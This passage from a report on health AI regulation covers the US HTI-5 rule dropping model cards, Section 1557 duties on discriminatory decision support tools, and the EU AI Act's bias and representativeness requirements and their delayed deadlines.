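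ONC later proposed removing the model card requirement entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5). It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the requirement would end the day ONC published the final rule. ONC has since issued that rule, which it describes in *HTI-5 Final Rule* as removing and revising requirements to cut developers' costs. Hospitals can therefore no longer rely on federal rules to get them results by patient group, and should ask for those results before they buy. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers model contract clauses and a checklist for this purpose.

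A third rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination by hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, this includes discrimination through patient care decision support tools. The regulation gave organisations until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, not its results. A search for tools that use race would have missed the spending-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not one of its inputs.

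The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring stratified evaluation. Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
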